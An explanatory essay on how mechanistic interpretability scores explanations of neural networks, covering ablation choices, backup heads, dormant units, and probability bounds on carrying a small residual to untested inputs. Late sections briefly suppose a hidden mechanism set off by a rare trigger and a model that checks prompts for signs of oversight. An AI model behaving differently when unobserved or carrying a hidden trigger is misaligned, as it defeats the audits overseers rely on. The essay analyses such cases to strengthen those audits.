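# Whether a small unexplained residual rules out other mechanisms on untested inputs

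## How an explanation of a neural network is scored, and what the residual is

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by describing the computation inside it. An explanation rarely covers the whole network, so researchers test it by running the explained part on its own, or a simpler stand-in for the network, on a sample of inputs and reporting how much of the original behaviour this reproduces. The behaviour it does not reproduce is the residual. A small residual supports the explanation. Whether it also rules out another mechanism elsewhere in the network, one that might take over on inputs unlike the sample, depends a good deal on how the score works.

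### Components, activations and circuits

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a number, the logit, for every token that could come next. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it. Most current language models are transformers, which process the text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. A component's activation is the vector of numbers it outputs on a given input. Later components use the outputs of earlier ones, so one can draw the whole model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges show how information flows between them. A circuit is a subset of that graph that researchers think is responsible for some behaviour.

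The most-studied example is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which explains how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, finishes a line like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The paper's circuit contains 26 of the heads. Some detect the name that occurs twice, others steer attention away from it, and a last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. A mechanism is a part of the computation that produces a behaviour by describable steps like these.

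### Switching off the rest

To find out what a circuit can do alone, researchers ablate everything outside it, which means they overwrite each outside component's activation with another value. Zero is the simplest choice, but it is arbitrary, and later components may rely on an earlier component's usual output as a constant term. Wang and colleagues instead replaced each activation with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, so that no name was the correct answer. Another option is resampling, which replaces the activation with the one the component had on some other input.

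Mean and resampling ablation remove the information in a component that varies across the reference inputs and keep whatever is constant, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. If every reference sentence is about one person giving something to another, that fact survives the ablation, and the circuit can use it without having to compute it.

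### The score

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define the faithfulness score as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of performance averaged over the test inputs, often the difference between the logits of the right and the wrong answer. M is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model's average performance, and 0 means that it only matches the fully ablated model's. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) note in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that the score exceeds 1 when the circuit outperforms the full model and is negative when the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model.

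Wang and colleagues used a simpler version without the baseline. The full model's average logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of it. The circuit therefore achieved 87% of the model's performance, leaving a residual of 13%.

The same idea works with prediction loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and lower is better. Writing L for average loss,

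loss recovered = (L(∅) − L(C)) / (L(∅) − L(M))

Suppose a model has a loss of 3 nats per token, ablating everything raises the loss to 10, and running the explanation in the model's place gives a loss of 3.07. The explanation recovers 6.93 of the 7 nats that ablation added, or 99%. The remaining gap of 0.07 nats per token means that the explanation gives the correct token about 7% less probability, on geometric average, than the model does.

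The 99% score depends heavily on the ablation baseline of 10 nats. Guessing evenly among about 22,000 tokens would give the same loss, so much of the 7-nat difference between the baseline and the model's own loss is easy to recover. If a gentler ablation gave a baseline of 4 nats, the same explanation with the same gap of 0.07 nats would score 93%.

### A high score that loses to a constant guess

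In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues studied a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Their method, causal scrubbing, starts from a hypothesis written as a small graph of what each part of the network computes. An algorithm then makes every swap of activations that should leave the loss unchanged if the hypothesis is true. Parts that the researchers consider irrelevant receive activations from random inputs. A part that is thought to represent a feature, such as whether the string has as many opening as closing parentheses, receives its activation from another string that agrees on that feature.

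The network itself had a loss of 0.0003. As a baseline, Chan and colleagues shuffled the correct labels among the inputs, which gave a loss of 4.30. Their most detailed hypothesis had a loss of 1.22, so it recovered 72% of the loss.

About 26% of the strings were balanced. A program that ignores the string and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a loss of 0.573, less than half that of the scrubbed network. With this constant guess as the baseline, the 72% score becomes roughly −113%. Under the shuffled baseline, an explanation must score about 87% to match the constant guess.

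The shuffled baseline has a very high loss because the network is confident, and a confident answer paired with the wrong label incurs a large penalty. Chan and colleagues chose this baseline because they wanted to explain why the network makes the guesses it makes, and they warn that the percentage means little as a fraction. The explanation did capture something, since the scrubbed network still classified 82% of strings correctly, against 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Its loss was poor largely because it was confident in its mistakes too. Still, "72% recovered" does not mean that nearly three-quarters of the network is understood, because the high baseline loss inflates the percentage.

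The same experiments show that a hypothesis can score high because it makes few claims. A coarser hypothesis, that three heads carry the results of the relevant tests to the output, recovered 93%. The score fell as the researchers added claims about how the heads get their information. The least specific hypothesis, that the network as a whole computes whether the string is balanced, recovers 100% but does not explain how the network computes it.

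A wrong hypothesis can still score 100%, because the loss is averaged over inputs. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of a program that adds up a list of numbers and then mistakenly adds 2. The false hypothesis that the program ignores the last number recovers all of the loss, because the swaps lower the loss on some lists exactly as much as they raise it on others.

### The ablation and the inputs

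The score depends as much on the choice of ablation as on the baseline. Miller and colleagues list six decisions involved in designing an ablation, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to ablate a component's whole output or only single connections. They compared seven earlier studies and found no two that made the same choices. For instance, Wang and colleagues described their circuit by its connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues varied such details on published circuits, the scores changed substantially. They concluded that a score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit.

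The replacement value used in an ablation helps define the task. Mueller and colleagues observe that if the ablation swaps one name for a random name, the circuit has to choose the right name over a random one, which is a different task from producing the right name.

These distortions can affect some circuits more than others, and fairly often the better circuit doesn't score higher. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, scores circuits on six criteria because changing the ablation can reverse how a single faithfulness metric ranks discovery methods. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size found by the same automated method, and the circuit with the higher faithfulness score sometimes ranked lower on a behavioural test. Changing the ablation altered how often this happened.

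The score also depends on the inputs. Rai and colleagues tested the model Qwen2.5-7B on prompts that place several objects in labelled boxes and end with a question about what a certain box contains. A circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object, although both would ordinarily be described as the same task.

Mixing the inputs can hide such a difference. Rai and colleagues pooled the box questions with arithmetic, this time on Llama-3.1-8B, and found a single circuit that scored 0.70 on the box questions and 0.92 on arithmetic. A circuit found on arithmetic alone had scored −0.17 on the box questions. The pooled circuit was mostly a union of two different circuits, which could not be inferred from its score.

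### Replacement models

Researchers can also build a replacement model by training a more readable model to imitate parts of a network and running it in their place. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this by training a "cross-layer transcoder" to reproduce the outputs of a language model's MLPs. The transcoder is made of units called features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many match a recognisable concept. With the best transcoder for an 18-layer research model, the top next token matched the original model's about half the time on a set of prompts chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard for the original model.

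Half is too low for a close study of the original, so for each single prompt Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back in as fixed terms and hold the attention patterns at their original values. The output then equals the original's exactly. The residual has not gone away, however. It has moved from the output into "error nodes", which feed the rest of the computation and have no explanation of their own. (An exact match also leaves open whether the replacement computes its answer by the same steps.)

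An attribution graph shows how features and error nodes influence one another and the output on a given prompt, and two scores measure how much of that influence the features account for. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines completeness as the share of each node's input that comes from features or prompt tokens rather than error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that matter more for the output. The replacement score is stricter, since it is the share of paths from prompt to output that run entirely through features. One representative graph from Ameisen and colleagues scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and a small Llama model. Neither score counts what the method does not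 try to explain, such as why the attention heads attended where they did.

### Two meanings of "completeness"

The word had an earlier and quite different use. Wang and colleagues imagined a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and gives the right answer if either one does. A researcher who finds just one of them will measure perfect faithfulness and miss half of the machinery. Their completeness test is meant to catch this. Remove the same set of components K from the circuit and from the full model, and compare what is left:

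|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

where F is the average logit difference. The circuit is complete if this number stays small for every choice of K.

The worry arose when Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once and performance dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added these backup heads to the circuit. Random choices of K then turned up no serious disagreement between circuit and model, but a search for bad cases found sets where the two differed by up to 3.09, out of an original 3.56. They also tried a naive circuit without the backup heads, which was much easier to show incomplete. It came within 0.1 of the full model, compared with 0.46 for the fuller circuit, so choosing by faithfulness alone would have favored the less complete circuit.

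Some later work runs this test only with K as the entire circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses "completeness" for the performance that remains after removing the whole circuit, so 0 is ideal. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) measures nearly the same thing and calls it "kill". Its reason for doing so is that faithfulness shows what a circuit can support, but the intact model may depend on the circuit much less than faithfulness suggests.

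A completeness of 0.95 in an attribution graph is no evidence of completeness in Wang's sense. The graph divides up the influence that was active on one prompt, whereas Wang's test measures how the model behaves when parts of it are removed. The graph's score can therefore miss a backup mechanism that is inactive on that prompt.

### From the sample to everything else

All of these scores are computed on inputs drawn from a test distribution, P. For the indirect-object circuit, P consists of 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. For the parenthesis checker, it consists of random strings. Chan and colleagues left out the adversarial strings also used to train the network, partly because the network struggles with them. The target distribution, Q, is the one somebody wants to draw a conclusion about. It might be ordinary text, or whatever users type after release,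 including inputs that P would never produce.

A 99% score on P may not rule out other mechanisms on Q. The argument that it does has two steps. The first is that nothing outside the explanation drives the behaviour, because the residual on P is small. The second is that nothing else will therefore drive it on Q.

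## What "no other mechanism" can mean

The first step of that argument, that nothing outside the explanation drives the behaviour on P, can mean at least three different things. With the step to Q, that makes four claims:

1. Sufficiency: the explanation reproduces the behaviour on P.
2. Sole mechanism: nothing else helps to produce the behaviour on P.
3. No backup: nothing else could produce it on P if the explained mechanism failed.
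4. No other mechanism on Q: nothing outside the explanation drives the behaviour on the inputs that somebody wants a conclusion about.

Sufficiency is the only item on the list that a faithfulness score tests directly. A high score means the explained part was enough, at least on average and with the ablation used.

Each claim takes more evidence to support than the one above it, but a claim doesn't always imply the ones above it. If a network has a backup mechanism that no real input activates, the no-backup claim is false, but the claim about Q could still be true.

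A mechanism can also be enough to explain a network's behaviour without being the only one that does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested this by searching the possible explanations of very small networks trained on Boolean functions (rules that turn a few true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output). Several circuits in the same network could each reproduce its behaviour with zero error, and the logic of a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways.

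Larger models give similar results. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes two subnetworks that both perform the indirect-object task with perfect accuracy but share only 4.1% of their combined parts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found more than one valid circuit for the same task in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

These models may not be running several mechanisms at once, because two circuits can be different selections of components from one computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* leans towards that reading, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the choices that go into a circuit analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Faithfulness scores can't settle the disagreement, because two circuits can both score well whether they reflect one mechanism or several.

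An alternative mechanism is one that can drive the behaviour but is missing from the explanation. Whether it shows up in the residual depends on what it does on P. It may be dormant there, or it may be a backup that acts only when the main mechanism is gone. It may handle some of the inputs and be mixed into the same circuit as the mechanism that handles the rest. Or it may always run but give a constant result on P.

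### A dormant unit

Take a network with two inputs, x and t, and the output

f(x, t) = g(x) + 10·ReLU(t − 1)

ReLU, a function used in many neural networks, returns its argument if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose researchers have worked out g completely, and t lies between 0 and 1 on every input from P. Then t − 1 is never positive on those inputs, so the extra unit outputs 0, g(x) alone matches the network exactly, and the residual is 0 on every one of them. But on an input outside P where t = 2, the unit adds 10.

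Ablating the unit doesn't help detect it either. The unit is always 0 on P, so zero, mean and resampling ablation all replace 0 with 0. Its gradient is also 0 for t below 1, so methods that estimate a component's importance from gradients will assign it none. More data from P would not make the unit detectable by any of these methods.

Removing g doesn't activate the unit, so all three claims about P are true of this network: g is sufficient, it is the only active mechanism, and it has no backup. The claim about Q is still false if Q contains any input with t above 1.

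Anyone who reads the formula can see the unit, but such a unit would be harder to find in a network with billions of weights. The example doesn't show how common such units are in trained models, only that their absence can't be inferred from the score.

### Backups and the two rocks

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects the trouble with backups to an old puzzle about causation. Ablation experiments rely on the idea that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by this test neither rock broke it. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination.

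The same thing happens in a network when a later component saturates. Let two neurons, a₁ and a₂, both equal 1, and let the output be min(1, a₁ + a₂). Removing either neuron leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. An explanation containing only a₁ gets a perfect score, and so does one containing only a₂.

Mueller distinguishes overdetermination from preemption, where the first cause also stops the second from having any effect. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, Billy's rock can't break it. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a case of preemption. Such cases are easier to find, because researchers can remove the mechanism they already know and see what takes over. With overdetermination, they may have to search over sets of components with little guidance on where to start.

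Mueller cautions that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Causes in a network usually add up, so removing either of two causes measurably weakens the effect.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) picked groups of 12 neurons in three small language models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The models had to answer two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to the answer "Scar". Overwriting the 12 neurons with their activations from the easier question about the film's main character often changed the answer to "Simba". In 28 cases, overwriting the full group made the model prefer the intermediate answer, and in 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so alone. This shows that separate sets of neurons can each change an answer, which is weaker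 than showing that two natural mechanisms produce the same answer at once.

### What the measured effect contains

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out what goes wrong mathematically. In activation patching, researchers usually run a model on a normal prompt and overwrite one component's activation with the value it has on an altered prompt. The resulting change in the output is a sum:

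measured effect = pure effect + interaction

To get the pure effect, one places the component's normal activation into a run on the altered prompt. The interaction is the part of the measured effect that depends on the state of the rest of the model. In the two-neuron example, a₁ alone raises the output from 0 to 1, so its pure effect is 1. Removing it from the intact network changes nothing, so its measured effect is 0 and the interaction is −1.

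GPT-2 small comes close to this. One of its name movers has the largest pure effect of any head, 2.575, but an interaction of −2.281 reduces its measured effect to 0.294, which drops it from 1st place to 12th. Four of the backup heads rank between 4th and 12th by pure effect but between 15th and 128th by measured effect.

The residual has the same problem, because it also measures the effect of patching a group, in this case everything outside the circuit. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the heads outside the indirect-object circuit, the logit difference fell by 1.44. (They used a different ablation from Wang and colleagues, who had reported a gap of 0.46.) When the circuit was already ablated, ablating the same outside heads raised the logit difference by 1.08. So these heads push the output toward the right name when the circuit is intact, but toward the wrong one when it is ablated.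 The residual of 1.44 measures their effect only with the circuit intact, and nobody could have derived the 1.08 from it.

The same experiments suggest that some of the documented backup heads are not really backups. Three of them have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present, so they seem to work alongside the name movers rather than replace them. Another head's effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed, and one that normally hurts performance starts to help.

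### Looking for backups directly

Researchers can look for backups by removing the main mechanism first. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that measurements on the intact model can't always identify a backup, because a perfectly dormant backup and a useless component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect until something else fails.

Their method ablates each candidate with and without the known mechanism in place, then ranks the candidates by how much their effect grows when the mechanism is removed. They tested it on GPT-2 small, using the three main name movers as the known mechanism. In pairs of one documented backup and one other head, the method ranked the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best intact-model score they tested.

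This tests the no-backup claim, but researchers need to know which mechanism to remove. The test also uses only inputs from P. It would miss the extra unit in the tiny network, because removing g does not change t.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent backups are usually part of the normal computation rather than dormant. They studied four language models that judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carry slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers changed that signal in steps, from full strength through zero to fully reversed, rather than deleting it in one go, and measured how much other units downstream contributed at each step.

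A component that activates only after a failure should stay at its resting level and then switch on. Yet 68 of the 81 units that Ahmad and colleagues tested followed a sloping straight line. In 52 of these, which they call counterweights, support for the verdict rose steadily as the main signal fell. Some counterweights oppose the verdict in the intact model, so part of the apparent rescue after deleting the main signal is a weakening of that opposition. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

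The figures from Gong and colleagues partly fit this picture. Their backups together already contributed 0.57 to the logit difference before the name movers were removed, and 1.68 afterwards. But fading opposition probably does not explain all of the recovery. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablated heads that retrieve the answer in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, and separated the recovery into weaker suppression and added support from other components. With ten heads ablated, added support accounted for 0.51 of the 0.97 logits recovered. With twenty or more ablated, it contributed at least twice as much as weaker suppression. These figures do not show whether the added support switched on or grew in proportion, which is what Ahmad and colleagues were asking.

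What a small residual can exclude depends on whether the other mechanism is a counterweight or a backup. A counterweight is already active on P, so omitting it from the explanation should change the score, unless its opposition happens to cancel the help from another omitted component. Omitting a backup that is inactive on P and switches on only under other conditions would not change the score.

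### Two mechanisms in one circuit

The pooled circuit that Rai and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B shows how a mechanism can disappear into an explanation. Half of the prompts were additions, and the other half were the questions about labelled boxes, a task known as entity binding. Rai and colleagues kept the 5% of the model's connections that mattered most on the mixed data and did the same for each task separately. The faithfulness scores were as follows:

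| Circuit found on | Score on arithmetic | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mix of both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit can do the other's task, but the mixed circuit does each task at least as well as the circuit for that task alone. The mixed circuit shares about 55% of its connections only with the entity-binding circuit, 15% only with the arithmetic circuit and 28% with both. The remaining 2% are new. Other pairs of tasks gave similar results, as did GPT-2 and a Qwen model.

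A circuit can include every component of a mixed-in mechanism even when the description of how the circuit works leaves that mechanism out. Researchers who describe the mixed circuit as one algorithm will be wrong about some of the inputs. The residual can't reveal this error, because all the components that produce the output are still running.

Inputs are harder to divide within a single task than between tasks as different as addition and questions about boxes. Rai and colleagues found that circuits often fail to carry over even between variants of one task. They propose grouping prompts that rely on similar connections before looking for circuits. When they tried this on GPT-2 with a mixture of indirect-object sentences and repeated sequences, the method produced seven groups, none of which contained both tasks. On subtler differences within a task, it was not consistently better than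 splitting the prompts at random.

Sorting may also miss a mechanism that serves only a few prompts. Its connections can look unimportant when averaged over the whole dataset and so be left out of the circuit, which leaves a small residual. Sorting cannot detect a mechanism that serves no prompt in the dataset.

### A constant result

A small change to the tiny network gives a mechanism that runs on every input:

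f(x, t) = g(x) + 10·max(1, t)

Since max(1, t) equals 1 + ReLU(t − 1) for every t, this network is the earlier one with 10 added to every output. The extra term is 10 everywhere on P and 20 at t = 2. Mean and resampling ablation on P replace 10 with 10, so the residual is 0. Zero ablation removes the 10, which makes the output wrong by 10 on every input in P. Whether ablation reveals the mechanism therefore depends on the replacement value.

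Yavuz came across a real example in Qwen3-0.6B, using ten questions about capital cities with two possible answers each. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. This result alone would suggest that the selected neurons matter for the question, but the margin barely changed when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, or with the average of those activations. The neurons' activations were nearly the same on every question, with a typical deviation of 0.12 against a typical size of 2.53.

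The two results are compatible. The model depends on the neurons' output, but on these questions that output carries no detectable information about which city is correct. A circuit tested by mean or resampling ablation could therefore omit these neurons and score almost as well.

A constant output can be a harmless offset that later layers are adapted to. It can also be the result of a check that came out the same way on every input from P. In an extreme case, a model might check every prompt for signs of oversight and always find them during testing. Zero ablation might show that the model depends on the result of the check, but not what the check is for or what would change the result.

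### Residuals that the ablation creates

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and attribute a residual to a missing mechanism when it came from the measurement. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common ways of intervening on activations all produced activations that differed from those the network has on natural inputs. Ordinary ablation carries a similar risk. In the terms used by Ahmad and colleagues, setting a neuron to zero or to its average can push its signal outside the range between full strength and full reversal.

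Such a state may activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs and affects the output only under the intervention. In their example, a network adds up the outputs of three ReLU units and chooses class A if the sum is positive and class B if it is zero. The third unit outputs zero on all the natural examples of both classes. A researcher takes the average difference between the activations for A and those for B, and adds it to an activation for B. The decision changes to A, as one would expect if that difference represented the class. But for one of the two B examples, the whole positive sum comes from the third unit, so the experiment supports the researcher's hypothesis through a pathway that the network doesn't use on any of the natural examples.

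Some unnatural states are harmless. For instance, if the next layer's weights cancel the change exactly, it can't affect the output. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a change is harmful depends on the claim being made, since one that leaves the final output alone may still mislead someone studying the intermediate steps. They add that keeping activations closer to natural ones lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but doesn't eliminate it.

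The tiny network, in its original form, shows how this can inflate a residual. Suppose t is the sum of the outputs of two attention heads outside the explanation. On each input from P, one head outputs 1 and the other outputs 0, and each is active half the time. Then t is always 1 and the extra unit stays inactive. Suppose also that the extra unit is in an MLP, and that the researchers ablate heads but leave the MLPs running, as Wang and colleagues did.

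Resampling the two heads from different inputs makes both output 1 a quarter of the time. When that happens, t is 2 and the unit adds 10, so the average error is 2.5. Drawing both values from the same input, or setting each head to its average of 0.5, keeps t at 1 and produces no error.

No input from P activates the unit, so it would be a mistake to count the error of 2.5 as behaviour on P that the explanation failed to reproduce. But the unit is real, and it would act on any Q that contains inputs with t above 1. The error is the only sign of the unit, so a researcher who dismissed it as an artefact would miss the unit.

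## What a small average error implies about other inputs

Even if an explanation passes every test on P, extending it to Q requires a further argument, part of which is probability theory. Let r(x) be a non-negative measure of the disagreement between the model and the explanation on an input x. It could be the absolute difference between their losses, or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures, also in nats, how far one set of output probabilities is from another. Let ε be the average of r over P.

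### Three bounds

Every input on which r is at least t contributes at least t to the average. The average therefore can't be smaller than t times the share of such inputs, which gives Markov's inequality:

P(r ≥ t) ≤ ε/t

If we assume for now that ε equals the gap of 0.07 nats per token from the earlier example of a 99% score, disagreements of 10 nats or more can occur on at most 0.7% of tokens, or seven in every thousand. An explanation that was off by 10 nats on those seven tokens and perfect on the other 993 would have exactly this average.

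To carry the average over to Q, write it as a sum over inputs, then multiply and divide each term by P(x):

mean of r on Q = Σ Q(x)·r(x) = Σ P(x)·[Q(x)/P(x)]·r(x)

If the ratio Q(x)/P(x) never exceeds some number W, the sum is at most W times the average on P:

mean of r on Q ≤ W·ε

If Q makes no input more than twice as common as P does, the average disagreement can at most double. But if Q contains an input that P never produces, the ratio has a zero in its denominator, so no finite W exists. The bound then gives no limit, because the value of r on that input was not included in ε. The dormant unit in the tiny network is an example, since t is never above 1 on P.

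Another bound survives missing overlap, at the price of an extra assumption: r never exceeds some number R on any input. The total variation distance between P and Q, or TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they share no inputs. Turning P into Q means moving a share TV of the probability from some inputs to others, and each move can raise r by at most R, so

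mean of r on Q ≤ ε + R·TV

With no overlap, the right-hand side is ε + R, which is weaker than the starting assumption that r never exceeds R. R can also be hard to establish. Loss has no upper limit, because the probability of the correct token can be arbitrarily close to zero. In the tiny network, the disagreement, 10·(t − 1), grows with t. Counting only whether the model and the explanation choose the same top token sets R to 1, but it ignores the size of the disagreements.

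### A rare trigger

Suppose an explanation omits a mechanism that is set off by a feature of the input, called the trigger, found in one in a million inputs from P. If the omission adds 10 nats of error on each of those inputs, it adds 10/1,000,000 = 0.00001 nats to the average, so a gap of 0.07 nats becomes 0.07001. Nobody would notice the increase, because the explanation's ordinary imprecision is 7,000 times larger.

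Now let Q contain the trigger once in 100 inputs. The ratio W is then 10,000, and the ratio bound on the average disagreement is 10,000 × 0.07, or 700 nats. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only about 10.8 nats, so a bound of 700 nats is useless.

If nothing else changed, the true average on Q would be about 0.17 nats. The ratio bound is much higher because ε is a single number that doesn't show which inputs the disagreement came from. The whole 0.07 could come from the trigger, in which case the disagreement would be 70,000 nats each time the trigger appeared.

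The total variation bound does much better here. If no disagreement exceeds 10 nats, and P and Q differ only in how common the trigger is, then TV is about 0.01 and the bound is 0.07 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.17, which is almost exactly right. But a researcher who has not found the trigger can't know how much more common it will be on Q, so they can't know TV. If an attacker puts the trigger in every input, TV is nearly 1 and the bound is just over 10 nats.

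A better explanation could still miss this trigger. The average error alone would exclude it only if ε were below 0.00001 nats. In the earlier example, where 7 nats separated the ablated model from the full one, that is a score above 99.99986%.

### Errors that cancel

So far the reported gap of 0.07 has been used as ε, which is often a mistake. Loss recovered uses the difference between the explanation's average loss and the model's, but ε in the bounds is the average absolute difference on individual inputs, which can be far larger. If the explanation's loss is 3 nats higher than the model's on half of the inputs and 2.86 nats lower on the other half, the averages differ by 0.07, but the average absolute difference is 2.93. Using 0.07 in the three bounds would then give limits about 42 times too low, at least where ε sets the limit.

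Letting errors cancel can hide a mechanism that looks like noise on P but matters on Q. For example, a rule of thumb that helps on some inputs from P and hurts on others may be the main thing driving the output elsewhere, and averaging removes the only trace of it. There is still a reasonable case for letting errors cancel. Interference between a network's components affects its output like random noise, and an explanation of why the model does well on average shouldn't have to reproduce that noise. A measure such as the KL divergence penalises an explanation that fails to do so.

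Miller and colleagues scored the indirect-object circuit on each prompt separately and found large differences. The middle half of the scores could span as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts. The order of the arithmetic also affected the overall score. Wang and colleagues got their 87% by dividing one average by another, and averaging the percentages of the single prompts instead gave a substantially higher figure.

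The most extreme of these scores probably overstate the problem. A per-prompt score divides the circuit's effect by the model's own effect, which is close to zero on some prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that extreme scores usually came from such prompts, while the undivided gap between circuit and model tended to be larger on prompts where the model's effect was large. On one prompt, the error score was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 connections and rose to about 80 as they added more connections. A score that high is mostly a result of the division. Cancellation can still occur without the division, because the undivided gaps can also be positive on some prompts and negative on others. The KL divergence for each input avoids both problems because it has no such denominator and is never negative.

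### What a sample can exclude

Researchers estimate ε from a sample, so they don't know it exactly. Call an input a failure if r exceeds some threshold on it, and suppose a fraction p of P consists of failures. The chance that n independent draws from P contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which drops below 5% once pn passes 3. So a researcher who sees no failures in n draws can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on P is at most about 3/n.

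A thousand clean draws put the failure rate below 0.3%. They would have only a 0.1% chance of including the one-in-a-million trigger, and a researcher would need about three million draws for a 95% chance of including it at least once. The ratio bound also applies to failure rates. After a million clean draws, the rate on P is at most 3 in a million, so with W at 10,000 the rate on Q is at most 3%. That is much more useful than a limit of 700 nats, but it still allows a trigger that appears in 1 of every 100 inputs from Q.

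All this assumes that the researcher fixed the explanation before drawing the test inputs. A circuit usually comes out of a search over data, so *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats it as an estimate that can change when the researcher draws a new sample from the same distribution. If the search and the test use the same inputs, the search may pick a circuit that happens to suit those inputs but does worse on others. With N candidate circuits, the limit of 3/n weakens to (3 + ln N)/n. If the search decides whether to include each of 1,000 connections, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, so ln N is about 693 and the limit is more than 200 times weaker. If the researcher tests the chosen circuit on fresh inputs, the limit of 3/n applies again.

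### The worst inputs for three published circuits

If averages hide bad inputs, one remedy is to look for the bad inputs. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, proposed judging a circuit by the inputs on which it departs furthest from the model. They also worked out how many draws this takes. To put an upper limit on, say, the 95th percentile of the disagreement, they sort the n sampled values and pick one slightly above the sample's own 95th percentile. For a percentile p and a safety margin m, they pick the value at rank k = (p + m)·n, rounded up. This value falls short of the true percentile only if k or more of the draws lie below that percentile, so

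confidence = probability that a Binomial(n, p) count is at most k − 1

With 59 draws, the largest disagreement in the sample is, with 95% confidence, an upper limit on the 95th percentile. This is the 3/n rule again, since 3/59 is about 5%. For the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.05 percentage points, the formula requires 31,236 draws. No number of draws puts a limit on the largest disagreement in P.

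The two researchers tried this on three circuits from earlier work. The first was the indirect-object circuit. The second, from GPT-2 small, completes phrases such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The third, from a four-layer model made only of attention heads, predicts the next parameter in a Python function's documentation. They used resampling ablation and measured the KL divergence, in nats, on a million pairs, each consisting of an input and a source for the replacement activations. They ran one version in which the source closely matched the input, for instance with the same place and object but different names, and another in which any source could go with any input.

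| Circuit | Source of replacements | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Indirect object | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The matched rows are the fairer test, since researchers found these circuits with matched replacements. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the harsher version by arguing that the published account of the indirect-object circuit doesn't involve the place or the object, so changing them shouldn't matter. But changing them raises the mean almost ninefold.

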